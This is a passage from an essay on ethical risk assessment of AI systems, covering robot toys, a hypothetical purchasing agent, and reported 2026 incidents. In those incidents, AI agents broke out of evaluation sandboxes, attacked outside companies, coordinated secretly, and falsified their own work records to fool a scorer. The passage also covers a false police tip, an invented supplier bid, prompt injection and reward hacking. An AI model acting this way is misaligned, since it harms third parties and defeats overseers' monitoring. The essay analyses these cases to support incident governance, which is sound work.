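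*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) applied a later version of the method to Purrble, a plush animal already on the market. The toy has a fast heartbeat that makes it seem anxious, and it seems to calm down when a child strokes it. Soothing the toy is meant to calm the child too. Its "AI" is a counter that adds a point when someone touches its back and subtracts 20 when someone turns it upside down. Even so, the assessors found that a child might come to depend on the toy and grow more anxious when it was lost or its batteries died, the opposite of its purpose. Some hazards, such as quarrels at home, came from the family and had little to do with the toy's technology.

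### Whether the scores mean anything

The Purrble assessors entered "L/M/H" (low, medium or high) for quarrels at home because the level varied so much between families. A critic could say that they should have done the same for most of the other entries, because a single letter suggests knowledge that nobody has. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as over-trust, and that culture and personality affect how much harm a person suffers.

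It isn't clear whether the letter rates only the likelihood of a risk or also its consequences. Winfield and Winkle introduce it as the likelihood, but they removed the childminder function because the risk "and its consequences" were so great. A battery fire and a worn-out toy in a landfill site both get M.

Numbers can make this worse. Suppose an assessor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. The purchasing agent's wrong orders are frequent but minor, so they score 3 × 1 = 3. A payment to a fraudulent supplier is rare but serious, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. The expected losses for these two were £20,000 and £30,000 a year, so equal scores are roughly right. But if the fraud cost £3 million instead of £300,000, the expected loss would be £300,000 a year, and its score would still be 3. Somebody would notice that mistake because the losses are measured in pounds, but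 distress and deception have no such measure to check the score against.

The best argument for rating hazards low, medium or high is that it helps a design team decide what to work on first. A team with 13 hazards and three months has to choose, and if it refuses to rank them it will probably fix whatever is easiest. It may also forget any hazard it leaves unscored. This is a fair defence of rough levels, but not of adding them up or comparing the totals of two products. Assessors can make the levels less misleading by recording likelihood and severity separately, giving a range with a reason for it, and having several people score alone before they compare results. If a psychologist rates addiction high and an engineer rates it low, their disagreement is more informative than a medium rating.

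The reply also depends on the assessors knowing what they are scoring. They can judge how likely a child is to trip over a crawling bear because they can picture it happening. Such judgments become much harder if the bear chooses its own methods.

### The same bear with a goal of its own

As an illustration that is not part of the published case study, suppose the toy company gives RoboTED the goal of keeping the child engaged, measured in minutes of play per day. The bear's software may choose any words, stories, sounds and movements that help, and it learns from the results. Real toys can already collect much of the data this would need. *Robofriend* (2023) describes a storytelling bear for daycare centres, designed to store no images. The bear records only how many faces it sees and where they are looking, but that would be enough to identify which stories hold children's attention.

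Several lines of the assessment now need rewriting.

| Hazard | Published measure | What the new goal changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tripping | Crawling sound | The bear may crawl into the child's path to get her attention. The sound still helps if the software can't switch it off |
| Addiction | Sleep function | The level rises to H, because longer play is now what the software pursues. It may break off a story at the most exciting point before it goes to sleep |
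| Deception | No language about feelings | The bear can sigh, or tell stories about a lonely bear, without using a forbidden phrase |
| Over-trust by the parents | No childminder function | A bear that occupies a child for hours is a childminder in all but name |
| Privacy | Immediate deletion | The software does better if it remembers what the child likes, so the measure conflicts with the goal |
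| Lack of transparency | Log of the last few hours | Habits form over weeks, so investigators would need a longer record, including what the bear tried and how the child reacted |

The lines of the assessment on battery fires, materials, repair and recycling stay the same. In most of the others, the original measure blocked one route to the harm. That was enough for a bear that followed a script, but this bear will find other routes if they lead to more play.

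Assessors can also find new hazards by going through the EHAZOP guide words. "Early" suggests a bear that wakes the child at night. "Opposite" suggests a comforting toy that learns she plays longer when she is upset, and so upsets her. The bear might also criticize her friends or ask her to keep their games secret from her parents. Assessors can give these hazards a rough risk level because they can describe each one and test for it with adults playing the child's part.

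The assessors can't score the one remaining line, which is that the bear keeps the child playing by some harmful means nobody has thought of. They can estimate how often it will do something new. Suppose testers record 1,000 sessions and sort the bear's tactics into kinds, and 12 kinds turn up exactly once. By a rule that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out, the share of future sessions with an unseen kind of tactic is roughly 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. For a child who plays once a day, that is about four sessions a year. The estimate assumes that future sessions resemble the tests, which will stop being true as the bear learns. It also counts a new knock-knock joke the same as a new way of frightening the child. The assessors should therefore enter "not scored" and explain that they have no basis for giving an M.

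A risk that has not been scored still needs a protective measure. The company could limit the outcome rather than the bear's methods, for example with a hardware timer that turns the bear off after 30 minutes regardless of what the software is doing. Or it could remove the bear's goal or its freedom to choose how to pursue it, much as Winfield and Winkle removed the childminder function. Removal seems better for a toy, because a child loses little if her bear simply tells a story when she asks for one.

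The manufacturer can't avoid this problem as easily, because it is paying for an agent that finds its own ways of buying. Its approval limit has the same weakness as the rule about feelings, since it blocks large orders but allows small ones. A weekly spending limit per supplier would stop ten orders of £900 to one firm, but the agent could spread them over ten firms. A weekly limit on everything the agent spends without approval would work in both cases, and for any unlisted method that involves spending money. Misleading a supplier costs nothing, so that risk needs a different measure, such as a person reading a sample of the agent's emails.

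Assessing RoboTED is also harder because thousands of bears will soon differ from one another. BS 8611 warns that robots which start out identical may learn different things and then pose different risks, and it says designers and operators should be able to identify such changes in each robot. A single assessment would describe the bear as sold, but would gradually become inaccurate for the bears in use.

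### Assessments that nobody reopens

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), an early study of practice, suggests that developers often didn't revisit their assessments. The researchers interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. The interviews covered Australia's eight voluntary principles for AI ethics and had a median length of about 37 minutes.

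Lu and colleagues describe the usual approach as a "done-once-and-forget type of risk assessment" at one point in development. In their example, a project went through a long privacy assessment and built in controls as a result, but nobody had planned for the system to keep changing. One interviewee thought transparency was needed only until it was clear that the system worked most of the time, and said that whether it still worked in ten years was outside the developers' control. But interviewees also expressed a strong wish for continuous monitoring after deployment. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, while human-centred values, such as respect for rights and diversity, came up in only three.

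This evidence is five years old, from before office agents were on the market, and comes from researchers at one institute. Lu and colleagues don't count how many of the 21 had done an assessment and then dropped it. Quoting the study as a finding about companies today would be unwise.

Later sources give only indirect evidence. In 2022, six years after BS 8611 came out, Winfield and colleagues believed that theirs was the first ethical risk assessment of a commercial smart robot toy, though companies may have done others privately. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined the BS 8611 method with a worksheet called an ethics canvas, but this was also a research project. *Who Owns The Robot?* reports that auditing services and frameworks exist for AI software but are still limited for robots. None of these sources shows how often firms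 reopen an assessment.

Winfield and colleagues want assessors to repeat an ethical risk assessment throughout a product's life, and they give some occasions for doing so in their assessment of Purrble, a toy. If the toy gets a network connection, assessors need to fill in the privacy section, which is currently empty. If adults start using it, assessors need to assess the risks to them separately. If it becomes popular, that alone will raise some risk levels, because more people will recognise it as a sign that its owner has mental health problems. The case for repeating assessments is stronger now than in 2021, because a vendor can change an agent's approval settings without releasing a new model, as Anthropic did in August 2026.

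A full reassessment after every change would tire people out, and they would soon start copying the old answers. The manufacturer could instead note beside each line of the assessment whether it depends on the model, a tool, a permission or a person. When the vendor changes the model, the assessors would reopen only the lines marked "model". To do this, they need to know what the product contains. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of reusable practices, includes a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. A contract could require the vendor to send an updated list before each change. While the assessors work, the firm could use another option from the interview study and switch the agent from making decisions to making suggestions.

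### Arguing that a system is acceptable

The directors need more than an up-to-date list of hazards to decide whether to approve the agent, because it may still be unfair to somebody even if there is a measure for every hazard. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers set out an explicit argument that a system is ethically acceptable in a particular use.

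An ethical risk assessment takes its form from safety engineering. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the public inquiry led the UK offshore industry to adopt safety cases, in which an operator uses evidence to argue that an installation is acceptably safe. A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for those claims.

In the version by Porter and colleagues, the smaller claims come from four principles familiar in medical ethics. The system should benefit the people it affects, do them no unjustified harm, respect their ability to live by their own reasons, and share benefits and risks fairly among them. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. Using the system is acceptable if no one affected could reasonably object to its use.

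For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that the firm may use this version, with these permissions, to buy parts for this factory. One supporting claim would be that the agent does not mislead suppliers, with test runs and a sample of its emails as evidence. Another would be that the buyer still makes the decisions that matter, which the firm could support with her record of catching orders planted to test her. A supplier could reasonably object to losing an order because of a false statement about a rival's bid, though not to losing it on price. She could also object to bearing all the risk of the agent's mistakes while the manufacturer keeps the savings, a problem that would not appear in any single line of a hazard table.

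The structure also makes it easier to see what has gone out of date. If the vendor replaces the model, the old test runs no longer support the claim about misleading suppliers, so that claim can't support the main claim until someone repeats the tests. The claim about the buyer may still hold, unless the new model sends her many more orders to read.

The word "reasonably" leaves a lot to judgement, as Porter and colleagues accept. They intend the argument to structure people's deliberation, not replace it, and they want the people affected to help build and check it. Their worked example is a hypothetical taxi service, so it does not show whether the method works on a real product.

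The people who write an ethical or safety case usually want it to succeed. When an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, the official review found that its safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise, undermined by the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A vendor writing the ethical case for its own agent has a strong incentive to make the same assumption. The directors of a firm buying the agent could ask a few suppliers, and someone in the firm who gains nothing from the purchase, to look for the weakest claim and say what evidence would change their minds.

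## Ethical accidents and how they are told from other failures

Suppose the directors approve the purchasing agent, and in its third month it tells a small supplier that a rival has offered the same bearings for £8,200, when no rival has offered anything. The supplier takes £900 off her price to keep the order. Nobody at the manufacturer told the agent to lie, nobody broke into its software, and nothing crashed. What the incident is called in the write-up will affect who hears about it and what the firm changes.

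The term "ethical accident" has no settled definition, but we can build one from two familiar ideas. An accident is a damaging event that nobody meant to cause. Ethical harm is the damage that an ethical risk assessment tries to prevent. A person can also wrong others without harming them, for example by driving recklessly but hitting nobody. An ethical accident is therefore an event that wrongs or ethically harms someone although no person meant it to happen.

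An accident can still be someone's fault, as when a driver reading his phone hits a cyclist. We also have to read "meant" broadly, so that it covers effects a person foresaw but didn't want. Bob had no wish to destroy Alice's car when he burned down his garage, but he knew the fire would, so it was not an accident. Similarly, if a manufacturer learns that its agent invents rival bids every week and leaves it running, the first lie may have been an accident, but later ones are not, because the firm has chosen to let them continue.

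Because the definition refers only to what people intended, an assessor can classify the lie about the £8,200 bid before knowing whether the agent had a purpose in telling it.

### Misuse, malfunction and attack

At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incidents for NIST (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In the second, the misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

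Misuse requires a person who wants the bad result, or at least accepts it. A buyer who tells the agent to invent a rival bid has misused it. A system malfunctions when it fails to do its job, and most malfunctions wrong nobody. An agent that freezes overnight and orders nothing until morning has malfunctioned, but it hasn't wronged the suppliers.

An ethical accident can also happen when nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. An agent that learned in training to get low prices, and lies to get one, is doing well by its developer's measure. Raunak and Cihon list such behaviour under malfunction, as "reward hacking and specification gaming". This classification is convenient for sorting incidents, but an investigator who relies on it may look for a bug when the fault lies in the goal.

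Cyberattacks are harder to separate from ethical accidents. If a thief breaks into the manufacturer's payment system, that is only an attack. But if the manufacturer's agent breaks into a supplier's system to check her stock, and no person wanted it to, the supplier has suffered a cybersecurity incident and the manufacturer has caused an ethical accident. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US non-profit investor in security technology, classifies AI incidents by intent. It counts unauthorised decisions, discrimination and user error as unintentional, and planted backdoors and poisoned data as intentional. This classification is closer to what an assessor of ethical accidents needs, although it doesn't record whether anyone has been wronged.

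### What the US agencies mean by a control incident

The nearest official term is "SI control incident", which NIST, NSA and CISA defined on 16 October 2026 in ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. It is an incident in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only measures that set the limits of the task or keep people in charge of it. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

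"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. Suppose a fraudster hides a sentence in a supplier's quote telling the agent to forward every other quote to him, a trick called prompt injection. The agencies class the forwarding as instructed, so they don't treat it as the main cause of a control incident. They do the same when somebody has secretly built a model to misbehave on a signal.

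According to the National Law Review, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The answer is useful because it determines the remedy. If a fraudster's sentence caused the leak, the manufacturer should look for the fraudster and screen incoming documents. If not, the vendor should examine the model, since every other customer's copy may do the same. However, being easy to fool is also a fault in an agent, and the suppliers have lost their confidentiality in either case.

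The main difference between a control incident and an ethical accident is that the first breaches the operator's limits, while the second breaches someone's obligation to other people. An agent that overspends its budget on machine oil causes a control incident if the sum is significant, but it doesn't wrong the oil company.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on exercises that require an agent to break into software and retrieve a secret string of text. The models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was the main driver.

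OpenAI let two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine what the agents had been trying to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

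An unintended flaw in the exercises made many of these agents' tasks impossible. They soon found a shortcut to the secret strings, but they believed the automated scorer would check the records of their work and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check. If so, about 700 agents attacked another company because of a false belief about how OpenAI would score their work.

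METR infers the motive largely from what the agents wrote, which is imperfect evidence. It is stronger evidence than one model's explanation of itself, because the agents also acted on their messages. For example, some ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the group. But METR had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and it describes those tools as often unreliable. It says only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

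OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

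Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them belonging to a security firm. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the one in the exercise, and broke into one company's application. Anthropic called these cases closer to a "harness and operational failure" (a fault in the set-up around the model) than to a failure of the model's alignment.

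In September, after its experiments with edited evidence, Anthropic put more of the blame on the models. It searched its training data for the origin of the models' biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It also disclosed a fourth breach that its first search had missed, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four breaches.

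An open internet connection isn't always a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

In October Anthropic reported some less serious cases, including several on government websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, while trying out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described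 no suspect. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

The time it took developers to tell anyone varied widely.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer told those affected or the public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face break-in | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | The earliest in April | 27 July | At least 88 days for the earliest |
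| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | September | More than seven months |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it to the police, and told the police department nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports.

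### Four hard cases

The two definitions agree on some events and differ on others.

| Case | Control incident? | Ethical accident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text that a fraudster planted in a quote leads the agent to forward rivals' prices | No, because an adversary instructed it | No, because the fraudster meant it |
| Human error leaves an evaluation connected to the internet, and the model, told it is in a simulation, attacks a real firm | Yes | Yes |
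| The agent cancels orders at short notice, as its instructions allow, and a small supplier can't pay her staff | Probably not | Yes, if nobody foresaw it |
| The agent invents a rival bid to get a discount | Yes, if the lie is significant and the firm's limits rule it out | Yes |

A small change to the planted-text case reverses both answers. Suppose a supplier's standard email footer reads "please copy all parties into your reply", and the agent sends her prices to every bidder. The supplier is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the action is uninstructed, and nobody meant the leak. The agent does much the same thing in both versions, so an investigator has to find out who wrote the sentence and why. Even in the original version, the manufacturer may have wronged its suppliers earlier by letting an agent that reads everyone's quotes email any address.

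In the connected evaluation, the human error doesn't rule out a control incident, since NIST, NSA and CISA include among their examples an agent that exploits "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". Whether the attacks were uninstructed is harder to say, because Anthropic had told its models to break into something and had set no limits on where they could look. The attacks probably count as uninstructed given the word "implicit", since an operator who describes a simulation clearly doesn't want attacks outside it. What the model believed doesn't affect whether this was an ethical accident, because no person had meant the break-ins at the three organisations to happen. That remained true when Anthropic changed its explanation.

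The agencies' definition leaves out cases like the supplier who can't pay her staff, where the agent stayed within its limits and the firm may even have wanted flexible ordering. The false police tip is a real borderline case. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic surely had an implicit policy against giving false evidence to the police. But a company can decide afterwards what its implicit policies were, so it can stretch the definition to include or exclude an incident. The manufacturer would do better to write down in advance whom the agent may contact and what it may claim to know.

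The invented bid is the hardest case to call an accident. If a human buyer had invented it, we would call it a lie. Ward and colleagues' test might even show that the agent intended to give the supplier a false belief in order to get the discount. One could therefore argue that an event shouldn't count as an accident if either a person or an AI system intended it.

That would be reasonable if we could reliably establish what agents intend. At present, a firm using the stricter definition would have to leave many events unclassified while it ran tests that might never settle the matter. It seems better to call the lie an ethical accident and record separately whether it served the agent's task. For the police tip, that entry would be "unknown". Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change. The police objected that an AI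 system had presented invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide, and that objection holds whatever Haiku was doing.

### Unknown causes and outside victims

The agencies' definition relies on a fact that is often unknown at first. When the manufacturer discovers that a supplier's prices have leaked, it won't know whether somebody planted an instruction. A firm that prefers not to report a control incident could assume that somebody did. Anthropic had every transcript and still changed its explanation within six weeks. The definition of an ethical accident has a milder form of the same weakness, because someone must rule out that anyone intended the harm.

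One answer is to classify an event by its effects first. The manufacturer could record "confidential prices reached a rival, cause unknown", warn the supplier the same day, and add the cause when it has evidence. The agencies' practices allow this. They ask companies that report voluntarily to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, as the National Law Review notes. The explanation can follow later.

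The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) also criticises the guidance, arguing that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and secondarily for those that deploy them, rather than for outsiders such as a police department with a web form. However, they do ask developers to set up a channel through which outsiders can report problems, to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with them.

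Those practices help a victim only once somebody has noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the break-ins themselves, and the small supplier has no way to know that the rival bid was invented. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said on 9 October they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. But a duty to notify doesn't make a developer search its logs any sooner. The manufacturer can reduce the problem by stating in every email that an AI agent wrote it and naming a person the supplier can complain to.

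### Records that the agent can't change

To know what a system did, investigators need a record made at the time. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store what the robot sensed and decided. The log in Winfield's fictional teddy bear is a simple version.

The Hugging Face incident shows why such a log has to be secure. The agents researched extensively how to change the records of their own work, because they thought the scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated were falsified in places, though only on a small scale. The main threat to a robot's record is damage in the accident, but an AI agent under investigation may also try to alter its own record.

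The October guidance therefore calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs. It also calls for companies to keep the model, its test environment and any actions a safeguard rejected. Keeping the model matters because a log shows only one run. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a concern from NIST's workshop that AI incidents are hard to reproduce, since a system may respond differently under similar conditions.

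For example, in July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, a research model, had stopped an attack on its own once it realised that the target was real. Anthropic could check this later only because it had preserved the model. When it restarted the model from points in the record of that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. The company now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

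The manufacturer can log the agent's orders and emails, but only the vendor can preserve the model. If the vendor deletes old versions when it installs new ones, nobody will be able to re-run the version that lied last month. The contract should say how long the vendor must keep each version and how soon it must tell the manufacturer about an incident at another customer.

### Who investigates

Winfield has also argued that serious robot accidents need independent investigators, who would combine the recorder's data with witness accounts, as air accident investigators do. METR's work at OpenAI came closest to this in the 2026 incidents, and its report openly discloses the investigation's limits. The investigators spent six days on the premises over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and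 planned remedies, and it could remove any non-public information from the report.

METR says that the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR relies on companies to invite it, whereas air accident investigators have legal powers and don't need to be invited back. METR admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

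METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have permission to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest questions, they would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Narrower investigations could publish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four breaches under an initial eight-week agreement.

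Legal advice may discourage companies from sharing what they learn from incidents. The National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings keep their legal protection. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but other companies can't learn from the findings if they aren't shared.

Even a correct finding can lead to a bad repair. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking a limit, the model may learn to stop mentioning it but still break the limit. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

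### Near misses

Accidents are rare, at least in a single firm, so learning from them is slow. Suppose the purchasing agent's spending limit and its human buyer stop 60 attempts to avoid approval in one year, while two get through. The vendor then changes the model, and the next year they stop 30 while one gets through. The fall from two to one could easily be chance, but the fall from 60 to 30 is about three times the variation expected from chance alone, so the manufacturer has good evidence that something has improved.

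The method works only for near misses that have the same causes as the accidents, and only if somebody records them. A spending limit, for example, will never catch a lie to a supplier. The count also depends on how much people search. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, compared with about 141,000 in the first, so a difference between the totals they found doesn't by itself show that the models changed. Aviation schemes encourage reports by giving pilots some protection from punishment, and the manufacturer's buyer will need the same protection if half the near misses are orders she almost approved.

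Companies can also share information about near misses. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reporting, in which a company notifies a designated authority of a qualifying incident, from continuous sharing among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Near misses are better suited to sharing, because few would qualify for formal reporting. The October guidance invites companies to send them to NIST and the NSA.

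NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which describes the agency's workshop report, IR 8621. One part will cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and another may cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The invented bid would belong in that second part, which NIST has not yet committed to producing. Workshop participants also warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A buyer who finds Monday's lie in a sample of the agent's emails on Friday can apologise to that supplier, but the agent may already have told 40 others the same lie.

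## Judging a technology before it exists

The directors wish they had considered the risk of invented bids before they signed the contract, but nobody had seen next year's agent then. In two years they will know the agent well, but by then half the factory's purchasing may depend on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough about its effects on society to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's words in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

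Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air or to social life. Today we know the effects, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things.

Collingridge thought that early forecasts were bound to fail, so people should make decisions they can correct rather than try to forecast better. He called a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to fix. AI researchers use "corrigible" to describe systems rather than decisions. Collingridge also advised people to keep several options open and to choose technologies that tolerate errors.

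The manufacturer could follow this advice by signing a contract it can cancel with a month's notice and letting the agent buy for only one production line at first. It could also keep a human buyer's skills current and store its supplier records in a format that another vendor's agent can read.

Croy objects that being able to correct a decision costs money, and that nobody can know how much to spend on it without some prediction. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew that cars would cause it. Mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy argues that if people knew nothing about the future, they would have no reason to prefer the correctable option and might as well choose at random. He thinks that for most technologies, people can predict some things to some degree.

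Croy is right that the directors need a prediction, but a rough one will do. Suppose the right to leave at a month's notice adds £6,000 a year to the fee, and being stuck with an unacceptable agent would cost £60,000. The clause is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 10% a year. The directors don't have to guess whether the agent will split orders, invent bids or do something nobody has thought of, whereas a rule against splitting orders helps only if the agent tries that.

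The clause doesn't help a supplier whom the agent has already misled. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and victims of the 2026 break-ins sometimes didn't. Even a firm that follows Collingridge therefore has to think in advance about where to look.

### The case for anticipatory ethics

Anticipatory ethics means identifying the ethical problems of a technology early enough to influence its design. The argument for it has three premises:

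1. Serious harm may arrive before anyone has a remedy.
2. Choices that people make now can affect whether it does.
3. People can know enough now to choose better than they would if they waited.

In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar set out four conditions that make judging a technology in advance especially worthwhile. Progress is rapid, research may reach the public quickly, the best and worst outcomes are far apart, and people have some influence over which they get. He thinks AI meets all four, though he accepts that the speed of its spread is contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that new technologies often take a long time to become products that people use, which would give others more time to watch and respond. Lazar replies that companies can deliver a new AI model as an update to software that millions of people already have. A manufacturer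 whose vendor installs each new model on release, for example, will have no time between the model's release and its use.

Lazar defends the premise about knowledge with the idea of a "technological horizon", the range of futures we can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. If we imagine a machine unrelated to any that exists, almost nothing limits our speculation, and we have no way to influence its design. If we also imagine a new society around it, we have to guess at everything at once. Within the horizon, we can ask the narrower question of what a certain ability would make more likely if a plausible successor to today's agent had it and the world were otherwise much as it is.

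For example, suppose next year's purchasing agent can plan weeks ahead and remember every email. Many small suppliers depend on one or two large customers, so the agent could play them off against one another for months, more patiently than a human buyer would. The directors can test for this hazard without predicting that it will occur.

A market in which most buyers and sellers are AI agents is harder to assess, because prices, contracts and the law might have changed by the time it exists. Lazar thinks even AI that transforms every part of society is probably within the horizon. He expects it to resemble today's systems and to arrive in a world much like today's, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. But a technology that rapidly changes every part of society would soon make the world unfamiliar, so his argument works better for the arrival of such AI than for its effects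 ten years later.

### When "if" becomes "then"

When nanotechnology was the fashionable subject, Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked this kind of ethics, which judges technologies that don't yet exist. He noticed that writers would start with a possibility and end by demanding immediate action, dropping the "if" along the way, so that readers were preparing for something nobody had shown would happen. One of his examples is the claim that if machines come to act more and more for themselves, we need to change our criminal codes to hold them responsible.

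Nordmann also thought that these writers put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann denied that this was reason enough to take it seriously. He contrasted it with global warming, a concern that didn't depend on any scientific breakthrough. There, people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

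One reply is that a careful assessor can make her claims conditional. She could write, "If the next model resumes an old plan after a week's interruption in more than 10% of test runs, the buyer will review its open plans every Monday," rather than, "Next year's model will plan weeks ahead, so we need a team to supervise it." The conditional version requires very little work unless the model passes the 10% mark. Some developers' promises about future safeguards take the same form. The firm should spend less on preparing for conditions that are less likely.

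AI has since met part of the condition about machines acting for themselves. That doesn't show Nordmann was wrong in 2007, because a criminal code for machines written that year would probably be useless now. He also suggested asking why we should accept a particular promise about the future now, which is a better question than what the future will bring. When the vendor says that next year's model will need far less approval, the directors can ask what problem this would solve for them. If the buyer is comfortably approving 20 orders a week, it may not solve any.

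### Determinism, hype and attention

Not everyone accepts that present choices matter. Some people predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone, a mistake known as technological determinism. They warned, for instance, that AI-generated content would wreck elections or that recommendation algorithms would trap everybody in an echo chamber, but the actual effects have been much less simple. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) report in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that developers can be fatalistic too, with computer scientists often believing that harm will follow no matter what they design.

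Lazar responds to determinism by looking for features that make an outcome more or less likely in a given setting. For example, leaks are more likely if an agent can email anyone than if the manufacturer restricts it to approved addresses. This approach works for choices the manufacturer controls, but those don't include how the vendor trains the model.

Genus and Stirling have a related worry that efforts at responsible innovation may go into deciding how to carry out a plan that powerful interests have already chosen. An assessment that begins after the directors have decided to buy an agent has this problem. It can lead them to lower the agent's spending limit, but it is unlikely to lead them to choose a simple reordering program without AI instead.

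Critics also say that anticipatory ethics helps AI companies sell their products by treating their claims about future abilities as credible. Lazar replies that a conditional statement is not a prediction that the ability will arrive. That is true, but a vendor can quote the alarming part in a brochure and leave out the condition. Assessors can make this a little harder by recording beside each future hazard what evidence there is that the ability is coming.

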